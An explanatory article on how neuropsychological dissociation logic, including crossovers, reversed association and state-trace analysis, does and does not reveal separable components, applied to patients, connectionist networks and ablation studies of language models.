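# What dissociation methods from neuropsychology can and cannot show about separable capabilities in AI models

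## How neuropsychologists infer separate functions from damage, and why the method is applied to AI models

Cognitive neuropsychology studies the structure of the healthy mind by examining what people can and cannot do after brain damage. Its main evidence is the dissociation, in which an injury impairs performance on one task but spares it on another. For example, some injuries leave a person able to hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds but unable to remember an hour later that they heard it. Psychologists infer from such cases that the two abilities depend at least partly on different components of the mind. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI models, mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They disable part of a model and record which abilities fail, or they change the form of a test and record whether the score changes.

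### HM and KF

The standard example comes from two patients known by their initials. HM had had epileptic seizures since the age of ten, and by his late twenties he could not work. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, reaching 8 cm back from the tips and probably taking the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. The seizures became less disabling, but Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that HM had unexpectedly almost stopped forming new memories. He did not recognise the hospital staff. Ten months after his family moved along the street, he had still not learned the new address, and half an hour after lunch he could not remember having eaten. His intelligence had not suffered. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a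 standard memory scale where 100 is average.

HM could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the method, counts as intact short-term memory. That description is based on digits and similar material, but HM's immediate recall of stories and drawings was far below average.

KF had the opposite impairment. He had fractured the left side of his skull, towards the back, in a motorcycle accident at about 17, and was 28 when Warrington and Shallice (1969) described him in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*. He always repeated a single spoken digit correctly, but he managed only 12 of 20 two-digit strings, 6 of 20 three-digit strings and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. Poor hearing or difficulty speaking could have produced the same scores, so Warrington and Shallice tested for both. KF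 caught all 20 occurrences of a given digit when asked to tap each time he heard it in a long spoken list. His scores did not improve overall when he pointed to printed digits instead of saying them.

KF's long-term learning was normal. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven trials. Twenty healthy people needed nine trials on average, and four of them had still not learned the list after twenty trials. Two months later, KF still knew seven of the words. His defect also did not affect all short-term memory equally, since he got 19 of 20 two-digit strings right when he saw the digits instead of hearing them.

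KF's case was a problem for the theory most psychologists held in the 1960s, that information passes through a short-term store on its way to a long-term store. The best-known version, by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, was later called the modal model. HM's case fits this theory easily. On this view, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, and HM's operation destroyed only the additional part. KF's case does not fit, because damage early in the sequence should block everything that comes after it. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

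*From short-term store to multicomponent working memory* (Baddeley, Hitch and Allen, 2019) describes how Baddeley and Hitch asked healthy volunteers to reason, understand prose and learn while repeating strings of digits. Longer strings lowered performance, but much less than the modal model implied. This result, together with the evidence from KF, led them to replace the single short-term store with three parts: one for speech sounds, one for visual and spatial material, and a system that directs attention.

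### Association, single dissociation and double dissociation

Patients often lose two abilities at once, a pattern called an association. An association is weak evidence that the abilities share a component, because two separate components may lie so close together in the brain that a stroke or blow almost always damages both.

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. The two abilities may be separate, but the impaired task may simply have been harder. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which doesn't show that the mind has separate reading systems for the two. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley reported a similar pattern in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50 per cent left the habit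 of running a simpler maze unaffected. A rat that has lost 30 per cent therefore shows a single dissociation between the two mazes, and the difference in difficulty is enough to explain it. Shallice calls such dissociations resource artefacts. Both tasks depend on the same resource, and when damage reduces it, the more demanding task fails first.

Hans-Lukas Teuber faced this difficulty in 1955 when he asked what the temporal lobes do. Damage to them impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Perhaps the temporal lobes served vision in particular, or perhaps they served both senses and vision was more easily impaired. Teuber proposed looking for damage elsewhere in the brain that had the reverse effect, and he named the combined pattern a double dissociation. By his definition, patient A performs normally on task I and badly on task II, while patient B, *whose damage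 lies at a different site*, shows the reverse.

Later cognitive neuropsychologists still required two opposite patterns of scores, but dropped Teuber's condition that the damage be at different sites. They wanted to know which components the mind has, wherever in the brain those are, rather than which brain region does what, as Teuber did. For their purpose, scores alone can count as evidence. HM and KF satisfy both definitions, since HM lost tissue from the inner temporal lobes and KF had injuries to the left parietal region.

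HM's case alone could be explained by difficulty, since remembering lunch half an hour later might simply be harder than repeating six digits. KF's scores make that explanation very hard to defend. Healthy people find it trivial to repeat two digits and harder to learn ten words, yet KF failed to repeat two digits and learned ten words as well as they did. Even so, Davies stresses that the step from a double dissociation to separate components is an inference to the best available explanation, not a logical proof.

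Researchers still disagree about what HM and KF lost. *Doubts about double dissociations between short- and long-term memory* (Ranganath and Blumenfeld, 2005) reviews later patients with similar injuries. People with damage like HM's often fail a short-term task, recognising unfamiliar visual objects after delays of only two to ten seconds. People with a deficit like KF's do badly at the long-term learning of spoken nonsense words. On this reading, the contrast may arise because the usual short-term tests use meaningless digits and the usual long-term tests use meaningful words. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017) defends two separate stores on other grounds. Norris argues that a short-term store must hold material a person has never met before and keep apart several copies of the same item, such as the two sevens in 7-3-7, and that merely activating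 long-term memories could do neither. Ranganath and Blumenfeld's objection counts against the names psychologists gave the two functions, which a double dissociation does not supply, but it does not cast doubt on the opposite patterns of scores.

### Three working assumptions

Neuropsychologists need more than the test scores of a patient with brain damage to infer the structure of a healthy mind. They also need certain premises, and Davies sets out three.

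They assume that the mind is modular, in a loose sense of the word. A stereo system is modular because the amplifier and the speakers each make a partly independent contribution to the sound, and the assumption is that the mind has components of this kind. (Some theorists, notably the philosopher Jerry Fodor, mean something much stronger by a module.)

They also assume subtractivity, meaning that brain damage can remove or impair components and connections but cannot add new ones. If damage could add components, a patient's surviving abilities might depend on parts that no healthy person has, and researchers could learn nothing about the normal mind from them. A patient may still learn a new way to do an old task, as long as it uses only components that were there before the damage. Inferences from KF depend heavily on this assumption, because he had eleven years to recover and adapt before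 Warrington and Shallice tested him.

The final assumption, universality, is that all neurologically healthy people share one architecture. They may differ in how well a component works, but they all have it. Without this assumption, psychologists could not pair HM with KF, because the two might have had differently organised memories before the damage. Universality also lets psychologists use evidence from a single patient to assess a theory about everyone. It does not let them average patients together, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different components.

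### What a language model is, and how researchers damage one

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after a given text. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Most layers contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the position of the current one. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are here", for example, a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to the point where the model has to predict the verb. The neurons then operate on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a single output number. The weights are set during training and then stay the same for every text. The numbers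 the model computes while processing a particular text are called activations, and they vary with the text.

Researchers usually disable a component by overwriting its activations while the model runs, for instance with zeros, and leaving the weights unchanged. This is called ablation. In one experiment in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), researchers zeroed one whole layer at a time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also disabled single attention heads, and compared the damage to the model's comprehension with the damage to its production of text. Researchers give the model the same test with and without the damage. Unlike neurologists, who can only study the injuries their patients happen to have, researchers working on a language model can choose the site of the damage, undo it at once, and begin every experiment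 from an identical undamaged copy.

Researchers borrow the method partly because it is convenient and partly because nobody designed language models with labelled compartments for grammar, arithmetic or anything else. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the puzzle that models appear to spread linguistic information widely and redundantly, yet disabling a critical circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task, can destroy one specific function. Neurologists have seen similar patterns in aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, and have a detailed classification that links the site of an injury to the kind of language that fails.

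Other researchers start from a question about the brain. Some studies of people suggest that language and complex thought use different brain areas, while others report interactions between them. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites this debate as its reason for studying models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ask why specialised brain regions exist. One old explanation is that they save energy, since the brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task reduces that use. Active neurons in a language model don't use extra energy in this way, so if specialisation appears there too, saving energy cannot be necessary for it.

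Researchers can also use AI models to study the human mind. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes doing this by comparing the errors of a model known to lack some processing stage by design with those of a large group of patients. This argument differs from double dissociation because it doesn't need a second, opposite case.

### Distinct, hidden, elicitable

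Researchers use these methods in support of three different claims about what a model can do.

One is that two capabilities are *distinct*, meaning that they depend at least partly on different components. When Han and colleagues disabled the neurons that mattered most for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but their reasoning stayed largely intact. When they disabled those that mattered most for reasoning about physical objects, the models wrote well-formed sentences that led to wrong conclusions.

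A second claim is that a capability is *hidden*, meaning that the model has it but its ordinary test score does not show it. For example, a model might do badly on a chemistry quiz when it must reply with the letter of the right option, but do well on the same questions when it can write the answer out. Its knowledge of chemistry might be called hidden because the first score alone does not show it.

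The third is that a capability can be *elicited*, meaning that better prompting, tools or further training can get the model to display it. If a model solves three out of ten programming problems when asked plainly, and eight once it can run its own code and see the errors, its elicited performance is eight out of ten.

Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for another, as KF's results show. When Warrington and Shallice read him pairs of digits at two digits per second, he repeated 8 of 30 pairs correctly. At one digit every two seconds, he repeated 29. They thought the slower pace gave his long-term memory time to store the digits, so they did not take the improvement as evidence of a healthy short-term store.

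## When a double dissociation rules out a single shared resource

Task difficulty is an unlikely explanation for KF's failure to repeat two digits, but it could explain some pairs of opposite dissociations. In 1988 Shallice showed that one patient can do better on task A than on task B, and another better on B than on A, even when both tasks depend on the same system and the patients differ only in how much of it they have lost.

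### How one resource can mimic a double dissociation

The argument treats a system as having some amount of a resource, such as a number of working neurons. Davies requires that damage to the system reduce the resource, and that the score on any task fall or stay the same as the resource shrinks. A graph of the score against the remaining resource is called a performance/resource curve. The curve may be steep in some places and flat in others, and its shape may differ between tasks.

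Suppose performance on task I stays high under moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task II declines steadily. Patient A has 80 per cent of the resource left and scores 95 on task I and 70 on task II. Patient B has 20 per cent left and scores 10 and 25. A does better on task I than on task II, and B does the reverse, so the two patients show opposite dissociations, yet one resource explains all four scores. A outscores B on both tasks, which is a clue that they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

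This can happen in a working system as well as in theory. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria trained a small simulated network on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular items, which did not. He presented some items of each kind 20 times as often as others. Regularity and frequent practice both protected items against later damage. When he weakened all the network's connections by the same factor, the curves for rare regular items and common irregular items crossed. The severity of the damage therefore determined which kind survived better, even though no part of the network served only one kind.

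### The crossover condition and its proof

Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. In a crossover, patient A does reliably better than patient B on task I, and B does reliably better than A on task II. For example, A scores 90 on task I and 30 on task II, while B scores 40 on task I and 80 on task II.

Suppose one resource explains these scores, and A has an amount *x* of it left and B has an amount *y*. On task I, A scored 90 and B scored 40. Having more of the resource never goes with a lower score, so A must have more of it, and *x* is greater than *y*. On task II, B scored 80 and A scored 30, so by the same reasoning *y* is greater than *x*. Both cannot be true, so no single resource of this kind can produce the four scores.

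Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give the same proof for experiments on visual awareness, with two experimental conditions in place of two patients. It works equally well for two ablations of one language model. In every case it uses five assumptions:

- **One quantity.** Both scores depend on the same single amount and on nothing else that differs between A and B. Poor eyesight in one patient would break this assumption.
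- **Monotonicity.** Neither score ever rises as the resource shrinks.
- **Same direction.** More of the resource helps on both tasks, or at least harms neither.
- **Same curves.** A and B took the same tests, and a given amount of the resource would have earned either of them the same scores. For patients, this relies on the assumption that healthy people share one architecture.
- **Real differences.** The gaps between A and B on both tasks are too large to be chance.

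The assumption about direction can fail in ordinary cases. For example, a test might have "yes" as the correct answer to half its questions and "no" as the correct answer to the other half. An ablation that only makes a model more likely to say "yes" might produce scores of 90 on the first half and 60 on the second. Another that makes it more likely to say "no" might produce 60 and 90. A single tendency explains this perfect crossover, because it raises one score and lowers the other.

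Even when all five assumptions hold, the proof rules out only the possibility that both tasks depend on a single shared resource. Several overlapping components, each used in both tasks, could still produce the crossover.

### Testing whether one patient's two scores differ

Neuropsychologists have often used a cut-off to decide whether a patient shows a dissociation. They count a score as impaired if it is, say, more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy people, and call a dissociation classical if one score is impaired and the other is normal. A patient who scores just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on the other meets this definition, even though the two scores barely differ.

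John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore also required that the gap between the patient's two scores be unusual among healthy people. To test this, a researcher expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the healthy average, which puts the two tasks on a common scale, and subtracts one from the other. The researcher then divides the result by the standard deviation of the same difference in healthy people, which is √(2 − 2*r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two tasks.

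For example, a patient might be 0.5 standard deviations below average on task I and 2.2 below on task II, a gap of 1.7. If the tasks correlate at 0.8, the healthy spread of differences is 0.63. The patient's gap is 2.7 times that, and fewer than one healthy person in a hundred would show one as large. If the tasks correlate at only 0.2, the healthy spread is 1.26, and about 18 people in a hundred would. People's scores on weakly related tasks often differ widely without any brain damage. (This simple formula treats the healthy averages as exactly known. With a small control group, the full test also allows for the uncertainty in them.)

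The extra requirement greatly reduces false dissociations. In the computer simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations*, the conventional criteria very often indicated a dissociation in simulated patients whose deficits on the two tasks were equal. Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria kept that error to an acceptable rate and still worked when healthy people's scores did not follow a bell curve.

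However, their test compares a single patient's scores on the two tasks, and a crossover depends on comparing two patients. Davies points out that two classical dissociations in opposite directions can still fail to give a crossover. Suppose the cut-off is 70 on both tasks, patient A scores 95 on task I and 69 on task II, and patient B scores 20 and 71. Each patient has one normal score, one impaired score and a large gap between them. But the patients differ by only two points on task II, which could be chance. A single resource would explain the results if task II hardly depended on it.

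Researchers can give two ablated copies of a language model the same thousands of questions and compare their answers on each one, although they have no group of healthy people to compare the model with. Comparing the two copies directly tests the differences a crossover requires.

### Reversed association and state-trace analysis

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and proposed looking instead for a pattern they called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define this pattern as scores on two tasks changing in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The two pairs can share a condition, so three conditions are enough.

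A single process cannot produce both findings if each score depends on it monotonically. The scores would always move together if more of the process helped on both tasks, and always in opposite directions if it helped on one and harmed the other. Ruling out such a process therefore does not require assuming that it affects both scores in the same direction.

In the example of the "yes" and "no" questions, suppose the undamaged model scores 75 on each half. The three pairs of scores are then 90 and 60, 75 and 75, and 60 and 90. One score always rises as the other falls, so there is no reversed association. This is the correct result, because a single tendency produced all three pairs. Patients A and B do show a reversed association once we add a healthy person who scores 98 on both tasks. Patient A scored 90 and 30, and patient B scored 40 and 80. Both scores drop from the healthy person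 to A, but from A to B one drops and the other rises. An undamaged baseline therefore turns a crossover into a reversed association when both ablations lower both scores, provided the drops from the baseline are also real.

Dunn and Kirsner believed that a reversed association showed two processes that could vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose one process has strength *p* and a second has strength −*p*², so the first determines the second. If the score on task I is the sum of the two, it equals *p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task II is just *p*, it keeps rising. This produces a reversed association even though neither process can change without the other. A reversed association therefore rules out a single process that affects both scores monotonically, but it does not establish that the processes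 involved can be damaged separately.

State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends the idea to any number of conditions. The researcher plots each condition as a point, with the score on task I along one axis and the score on task II along the other. If a single process underlies both scores, all the points should fall on one curve that always rises or always falls. Because real data are noisy, the researcher finds the best-fitting curve of this kind and simulates many data sets in which the true scores lie on it. If the real points lie farther from the curve than those in nearly all the simulated data sets, the researcher rejects the single-process explanation.

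Psychologists usually apply a looser standard, inferring two processes when a change of conditions affects one score more than another. This inference assumes that equal changes in the underlying process produce equal changes in the score, which is rarely true when the score has a minimum and a maximum. The same improvement in the process could add 40 points to a score of 50 per cent but at most five to a score of 95 per cent.

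Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed experiments that other psychologists had cited as strong evidence for two kinds of mental process. One set came from research on how people learn to sort objects into categories, where a well-known theory distinguishes learning by explicit rules from gradual, habit-like learning. Only 10 of 63 data sets gave significant evidence against a single curve. Of the 13 data sets that earlier reviewers had listed as showing different and often opposite effects on the two kinds of learning, only one gave such evidence. In that experiment, pressure to perform well improved habit-like learning and impaired learning by rules.

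Their other set concerned a supposed division between intuitive and deliberate reasoning. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, their judgements depended less on logical validity and more on whether the conclusion was believable. The original researchers attributed this to two kinds of thinking, but the results from the four conditions lay very close to a single rising curve, so a person's overall sense of how strong each argument was could have produced all of them.

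These results do not show that people reason or learn with only one process. An experiment with only four conditions is unlikely to detect a departure from the curve, and two processes may change together in a particular experiment. A significant result can also be misleading. Stephens and colleagues describe a category-learning study whose results seemed to require two processes only because the researchers had averaged over good and poor learners. Once they separated the groups, one process was enough to explain the results.

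### Ceilings, thresholds and severity in tests of AI models

A language model's test scores can violate the proof's assumptions or hide the pattern it requires. The most familiar problem is a ceiling effect. If the undamaged model has much more ability than task I requires, an ablation can remove much of that ability and still leave the score at 100 per cent. The same damage may halve the score on a harder task II, which would look like a single dissociation. A floor effect also hides damage, because a score already at zero or at chance cannot show further loss.

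Pass/fail scoring has a similar effect on individual questions. In Bullinaria's network, an output counted as correct if it was above 0.9 when it should have been 1, or below 0.1 when it should have been 0. As he removed connections, the signals behind all the outputs weakened gradually. Those that started close to the threshold crossed it first, so some items became errors while others remained correct. Anyone who saw only the errors might have thought the damage had affected only those items. For a language model, recording the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model gave it would reveal the gradual loss.

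Ceilings and pass/fail marks cannot by themselves create a genuine crossover from a single resource. They flatten parts of a curve or turn a slope into a step, but they never make a score rise as the resource falls. But they can produce false single dissociations, produce opposite dissociations like those of the patients with 80 and 20 per cent of the resource, or hide a real crossover.

Ablations that improve a score are more serious, because they contradict monotonicity. Suppose B has 90 per cent of one resource left and scores 40 on task I and 80 on task II, while A has 60 per cent left and scores 90 and 30. This is the crossover from the proof, but a single resource can now explain it, because losing some of that resource helps on task I. This can happen if one part of a model interferes with another. In *Reading Without a Reader*, one experiment measured how well models continued a sequence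 they had already seen. Zeroing a layer's neurons made the score worse by 2.16 in a model with 70 million weights, but apparently improved it by 0.27 in a model with 410 million. Researchers can check for this by damaging a component to several different degrees and plotting the whole curve, instead of testing only one degree of damage against the intact model.

Ablations also differ in severity. Zeroing an entire early layer may wreck a model, while zeroing one attention head may barely affect it, and comparing the two could reproduce the 80 and 20 per cent example. To avoid this, researchers can compare ablations that disturb the model's predictions equally. Crossovers don't require this matching, since neither damaged model is worse on both tasks. But crossovers are rare, and researchers who compare many components usually want to know only whether a component matters more for one task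 than its overall importance would predict.

### An attempt to separate comprehension from production

Some people lose the ability to read after brain damage but can still write, while others lose the ability to write but can still read. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Diego Saldaña Ulloa tested whether ablation could similarly separate comprehension from production in small language models. He counted a model as comprehending a word if it gave the correct written form a higher probability than one incorrect alternative. He counted it as producing the word if it would write the correct form when always choosing its most probable next token.

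With pass/fail marks, half of the double dissociation is logically impossible when the correct form is a single token. If the model writes that token, it has the highest probability in the entire vocabulary, so it must also beat the one competitor, which is all that the comprehension test requires. A model can therefore pass on comprehension and fail on production, but not the reverse. The reverse is possible in a few cases when the word is longer than one token, but of 50 items built for the purpose, only one met the conditions for a fair test under both of the required ways of splitting text into tokens.

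Another defect of his original test was that it measured comprehension and production on different items. The models scored 100 per cent for comprehension on one group of items and zero for production on another, so the apparent amount of dissociation was just the difference between the two overall scores.

Saldaña Ulloa then turned to graded scores and to ablation. He used three quantities, each a logarithm of a probability: *t* for the target word, *k* for its competitor and *m* for the model's most probable token. The comprehension score was *t* − *k*, the margin by which the target beat the competitor. The production score was *t* − *m*, which is zero when the model would write the target and negative when it would write something else. He disabled one attention head, one layer's attention or one layer's neurons at a time and recorded how far each score fell. To control for severity,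 he measured how much each ablation changed the model's probabilities for the next token overall. (The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.)

Saldaña Ulloa's index of selectivity was meant to identify components that mattered more for one ability than for the other. It put damage to production and damage to comprehension on a common scale and subtracted one from the other. But a few ablations did far more harm than the rest. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the largest loss of production was more than a hundred times the median loss. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of rescaling the scores, but the production term still far outweighed the comprehension term, and the index correlated between 0.94 and 0.99 with damage to production alone. In every model, the index rated the most destructive ablations as the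 most selective because it was really measuring how much they damaged the model overall.

He next replaced the amounts of damage with ranks. He ranked the components by the harm they did to comprehension and again by the harm they did to production, and used the difference between the two ranks as the index. This removed the influence of severity almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.01 between the index and the size of the damage. But the index could not exceed 1 on his scale, and with several hundred components, random shuffling alone could give one of them a value as high as 0.96. No component could stand out clearly from chance, however selective it was. A weaker test flagged some components, but it only checked whether the damage differed from zero, so it flagged ordinary ones too, and he withdrew the index.

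Saldaña Ulloa also measured whether the two kinds of damage tended to occur together among ablations of similar severity. They did in all three models he tested, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.48, which seemed to show that comprehension and production share components. He withdrew this result as well, because both scores, *t* − *k* and *t* − *m*, contain *t*. If an ablation lowers *t* by 2 and leaves *k* and *m* unchanged, both scores fall by 2, even if the ablation only made one word less likely. Changes in *t* accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in damage to production and 57 per cent of the variation in damage to comprehension. When he removed *t* from both scores by algebra, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. When he removed its influence statistically instead, the correlation was indistinguishable from chance.

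Controlling for severity could not have solved this problem. Two ablations may change the model's predictions by the same amount overall but change the probability of the target word by different amounts, and that probability affects both scores. The paper concludes that no pair of scores computed from the same next-token probabilities can isolate comprehension or production. Its evidence comes from particular scores in small models, so it does not support a conclusion that broad, but the failures of those scores explain why these experiments could neither find a dissociation nor rule one out. Saldaña Ulloa suggests two alternatives. One is to mark longer written answers against a reference. The other is to train a model with deliberately separate pathways for reading and writing, then check whether a proposed test can detect the separation.

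## From a double dissociation to separate modules

When two patients show a genuine crossover, no single shared resource can explain their scores. Neuropsychologists have usually gone further and concluded that the two tasks depend on separate modules. Their argument has four premises:

1. The opposite patterns of scores are real and not due to chance.
2. No single shared resource explains them.
3. Separate modules, with a different one damaged in each patient, would explain them.
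4. Nothing else explains them better.

People generally agree that separate modules would explain opposite deficits, but they disagree about whether other explanations are just as good. The answer depends partly on what "module" means.

### What counts as a module

Jerry Fodor set out the strictest definition of a module in 1983. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) describes a Fodorian module as handling one type of information and working quickly and automatically. The module is also "encapsulated", meaning that knowledge held elsewhere in the mind does not affect it. In a familiar visual illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Fodor also expected a module to produce simple outputs, have a fixed place in the brain, develop in much the same way in everyone, and break down in characteristic ways.

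Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, used a much looser definition. Bullinaria points out that a module in Coltheart's sense need not be hard-wired, innate or encapsulated. It only has to make a partly independent contribution. Shallice's term, "isolable subsystem", falls between these two definitions. It means a discrete unit of processing that damage can separate from the rest.

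Test scores alone cannot establish a Fodorian module. They may reveal a characteristic pattern of breakdown, but a patient's results on two tasks do not show whether a component is innate or encapsulated. At most, a double dissociation supports isolable subsystems or modules in Coltheart's sense. Even then, the two tasks may share most of their components. Davies notes that opposite deficits require only that each task use at least one component the other does not.

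### Counterexamples from allergies, athletes and eyesight

Two tasks can show a double dissociation even when they share most of the system that performs them. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that use the same system except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component ruins one task and spares the other, and there is no limit to how extreme the dissociation can be. He compares this to food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse. The same system digests both foods, with some small chemical differences, but someone who knew no anatomy might conclude that people have a separate system for each.

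This example shows that a double dissociation does not establish that two tasks use different systems. It is still consistent with the weaker conclusion that each task needs something the other does not, because the tiny components are modules in the loose sense. But a researcher who has only the scores cannot tell whether the separate parts make up 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the system.

Chater also describes a case with no specialised components. One athlete has blisters from the javelin but can still put the shot, while another has blisters from the shot but can still throw the javelin. Both events use the whole hand, but they press hardest on different parts of it.

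Davies gives the general form of this case. Suppose two tasks both need modules M1 and M2, but task I relies heavily on M1 and task II relies heavily on M2. Losing half of M1 might reduce the score on task I from 95 to 40 and the score on task II only from 95 to 85. Losing half of M2 would do the reverse. The result is a perfect crossover, even though both tasks use both modules. Destroying one module completely could reveal that the tasks share it, because both should then fail, whereas losing a module dedicated to one task should ruin only that task.

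Shallice gives an example of a double dissociation in which it is hard to identify discrete modules. Two patients have blind spots in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other sees at 15 degrees but not at 9. The cells for these two positions belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so Shallice does not count them as separate isolable subsystems. On the loosest definition of a module, any patch of the map could be one.

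Back-up strategies can also mislead us about which components a task normally uses. Chater gives the example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, both of which people normally do standing up and with the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. An observer who could not see the body might correctly infer that two components can fail separately, but wrongly conclude that the hand is used only for writing and the legs only for picking fruit. The assumption of subtractivity doesn't rule out this mistake, because each injured person relies only on limbs they already had.

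### A network that reproduced two patients' opposite deficits

Simulated networks provide more detailed counterexamples, because researchers know how they are built. The best-known one concerns two patients with reading disorders, PW and CAV. PW read 67 per cent of concrete words, which name things one can see or touch, but only 13 per cent of abstract words. CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Psychologists have used this contrast to argue that separate modules handle the two kinds of word.

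Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, reproduced both deficits in a network that had no part reserved for either kind of word. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as TART and TACT. Plaut and Shallice represented each word's meaning as a selection from 98 features, such as "brown" or "found in woods". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words only 4.7, since people find it easier to think of facts about a tart than about tact.

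The network used two pathways at once to work out the meaning of a word. The direct pathway turned the letters into a rough version of the meaning. The clean-up pathway corrected this version by passing it to ten extra units and back several times, until the network settled on the exact meaning. Other units then turned the meaning into speech sounds.

Plaut and Shallice randomly removed connections from one pathway, tested the network on all the words, and repeated each type of lesion 50 times. The averages below are for the lesions whose effects most clearly resemble the two patients' impairments.

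| Patient or lesion | Concrete words read | Abstract words read |
|---|---|---|
| PW | 67% | 13% |
| Direct pathway, 20% of connections from the letters removed | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Clean-up pathway, 70% of connections into the clean-up units removed | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Both the patients and the damaged networks show a crossover, so the network has more than one resource. But its two resources are stages in working out a word's meaning, and every word uses both. Concrete words have many features, so they get strong support from the clean-up pathway, which can repair errors caused by damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words have few features, get less support, and depend more on the direct pathway. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway therefore impairs performance on concrete words more than on abstract words.

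Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation by looking inside the undamaged network. Concrete words drove most of the clean-up units fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle of their range, as expected from the explanation. They had also predicted that abstract words would be closer to their final meanings than concrete words before clean-up began, but concrete words were closer. The advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe clean-up damage, and milder damage produced no reliable difference. This fits CAV, whose reading disorder was severe at first.

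Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used the model to challenge the assumption that selective impairments reveal modules dedicated to particular functions. Bullinaria accepts the results but thinks the disagreement is about terminology. The direct and clean-up pathways contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so we should expect damaging them to have opposite effects. The pathways aren't modules in the conventional sense, but a loose enough definition would include them. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word and describe what their models do.

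That would settle the terminology, but anyone who saw only the scores would probably still have inferred one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, and the network has neither. The counterexample therefore refutes the inference to a module for each task, but not the claim that the network has two functionally different parts.

A later simulation also produced opposite deficits by damaging a single pathway. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, built a network with only two sets of units, one for speech sounds and one for meanings, and trained ten versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They then removed a random 10 to 80 per cent of the connections from sounds to meanings. At every level of damage, some copies did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words. Damage to the connections among the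 meaning units impaired only concrete words. The network had therefore developed some division of labour, but damaging the sound-to-meaning connections alone was enough to produce the double dissociations.

### Network size, regularity and frequency

Some of the first simulations seemed to show that networks with no specialised parts can produce double dissociations. According to Bullinaria, he and Chater found in 1995 that these results came from networks that were too small.

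An output unit adds up the positive and negative signals it receives. In a small network, a single signal can be larger than the total because other signals partly cancel it. Removing the unit that sends it can then produce errors on a few items and spare the rest, so that one unit behaves like a module. In Bullinaria's later comparison, many signals exceeded the total in a network with 30 middle-layer units, but very few did in a network with 100. In larger networks, each loss had only a small effect and the apparent double dissociations disappeared, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Avoiding the artefact could take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the network needed to learn the task.

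A 1993 simulation by Marchman seemed to contradict this. Her network learned the past tenses of English verbs, and damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones, and frequent practice also protects an item from damage. To separate the two influences, Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied the relative frequency of the irregular ones over five orders of magnitude. He could make either kind of item survive damage better by choosing the right frequency. He concluded that Marchman had mistaken an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

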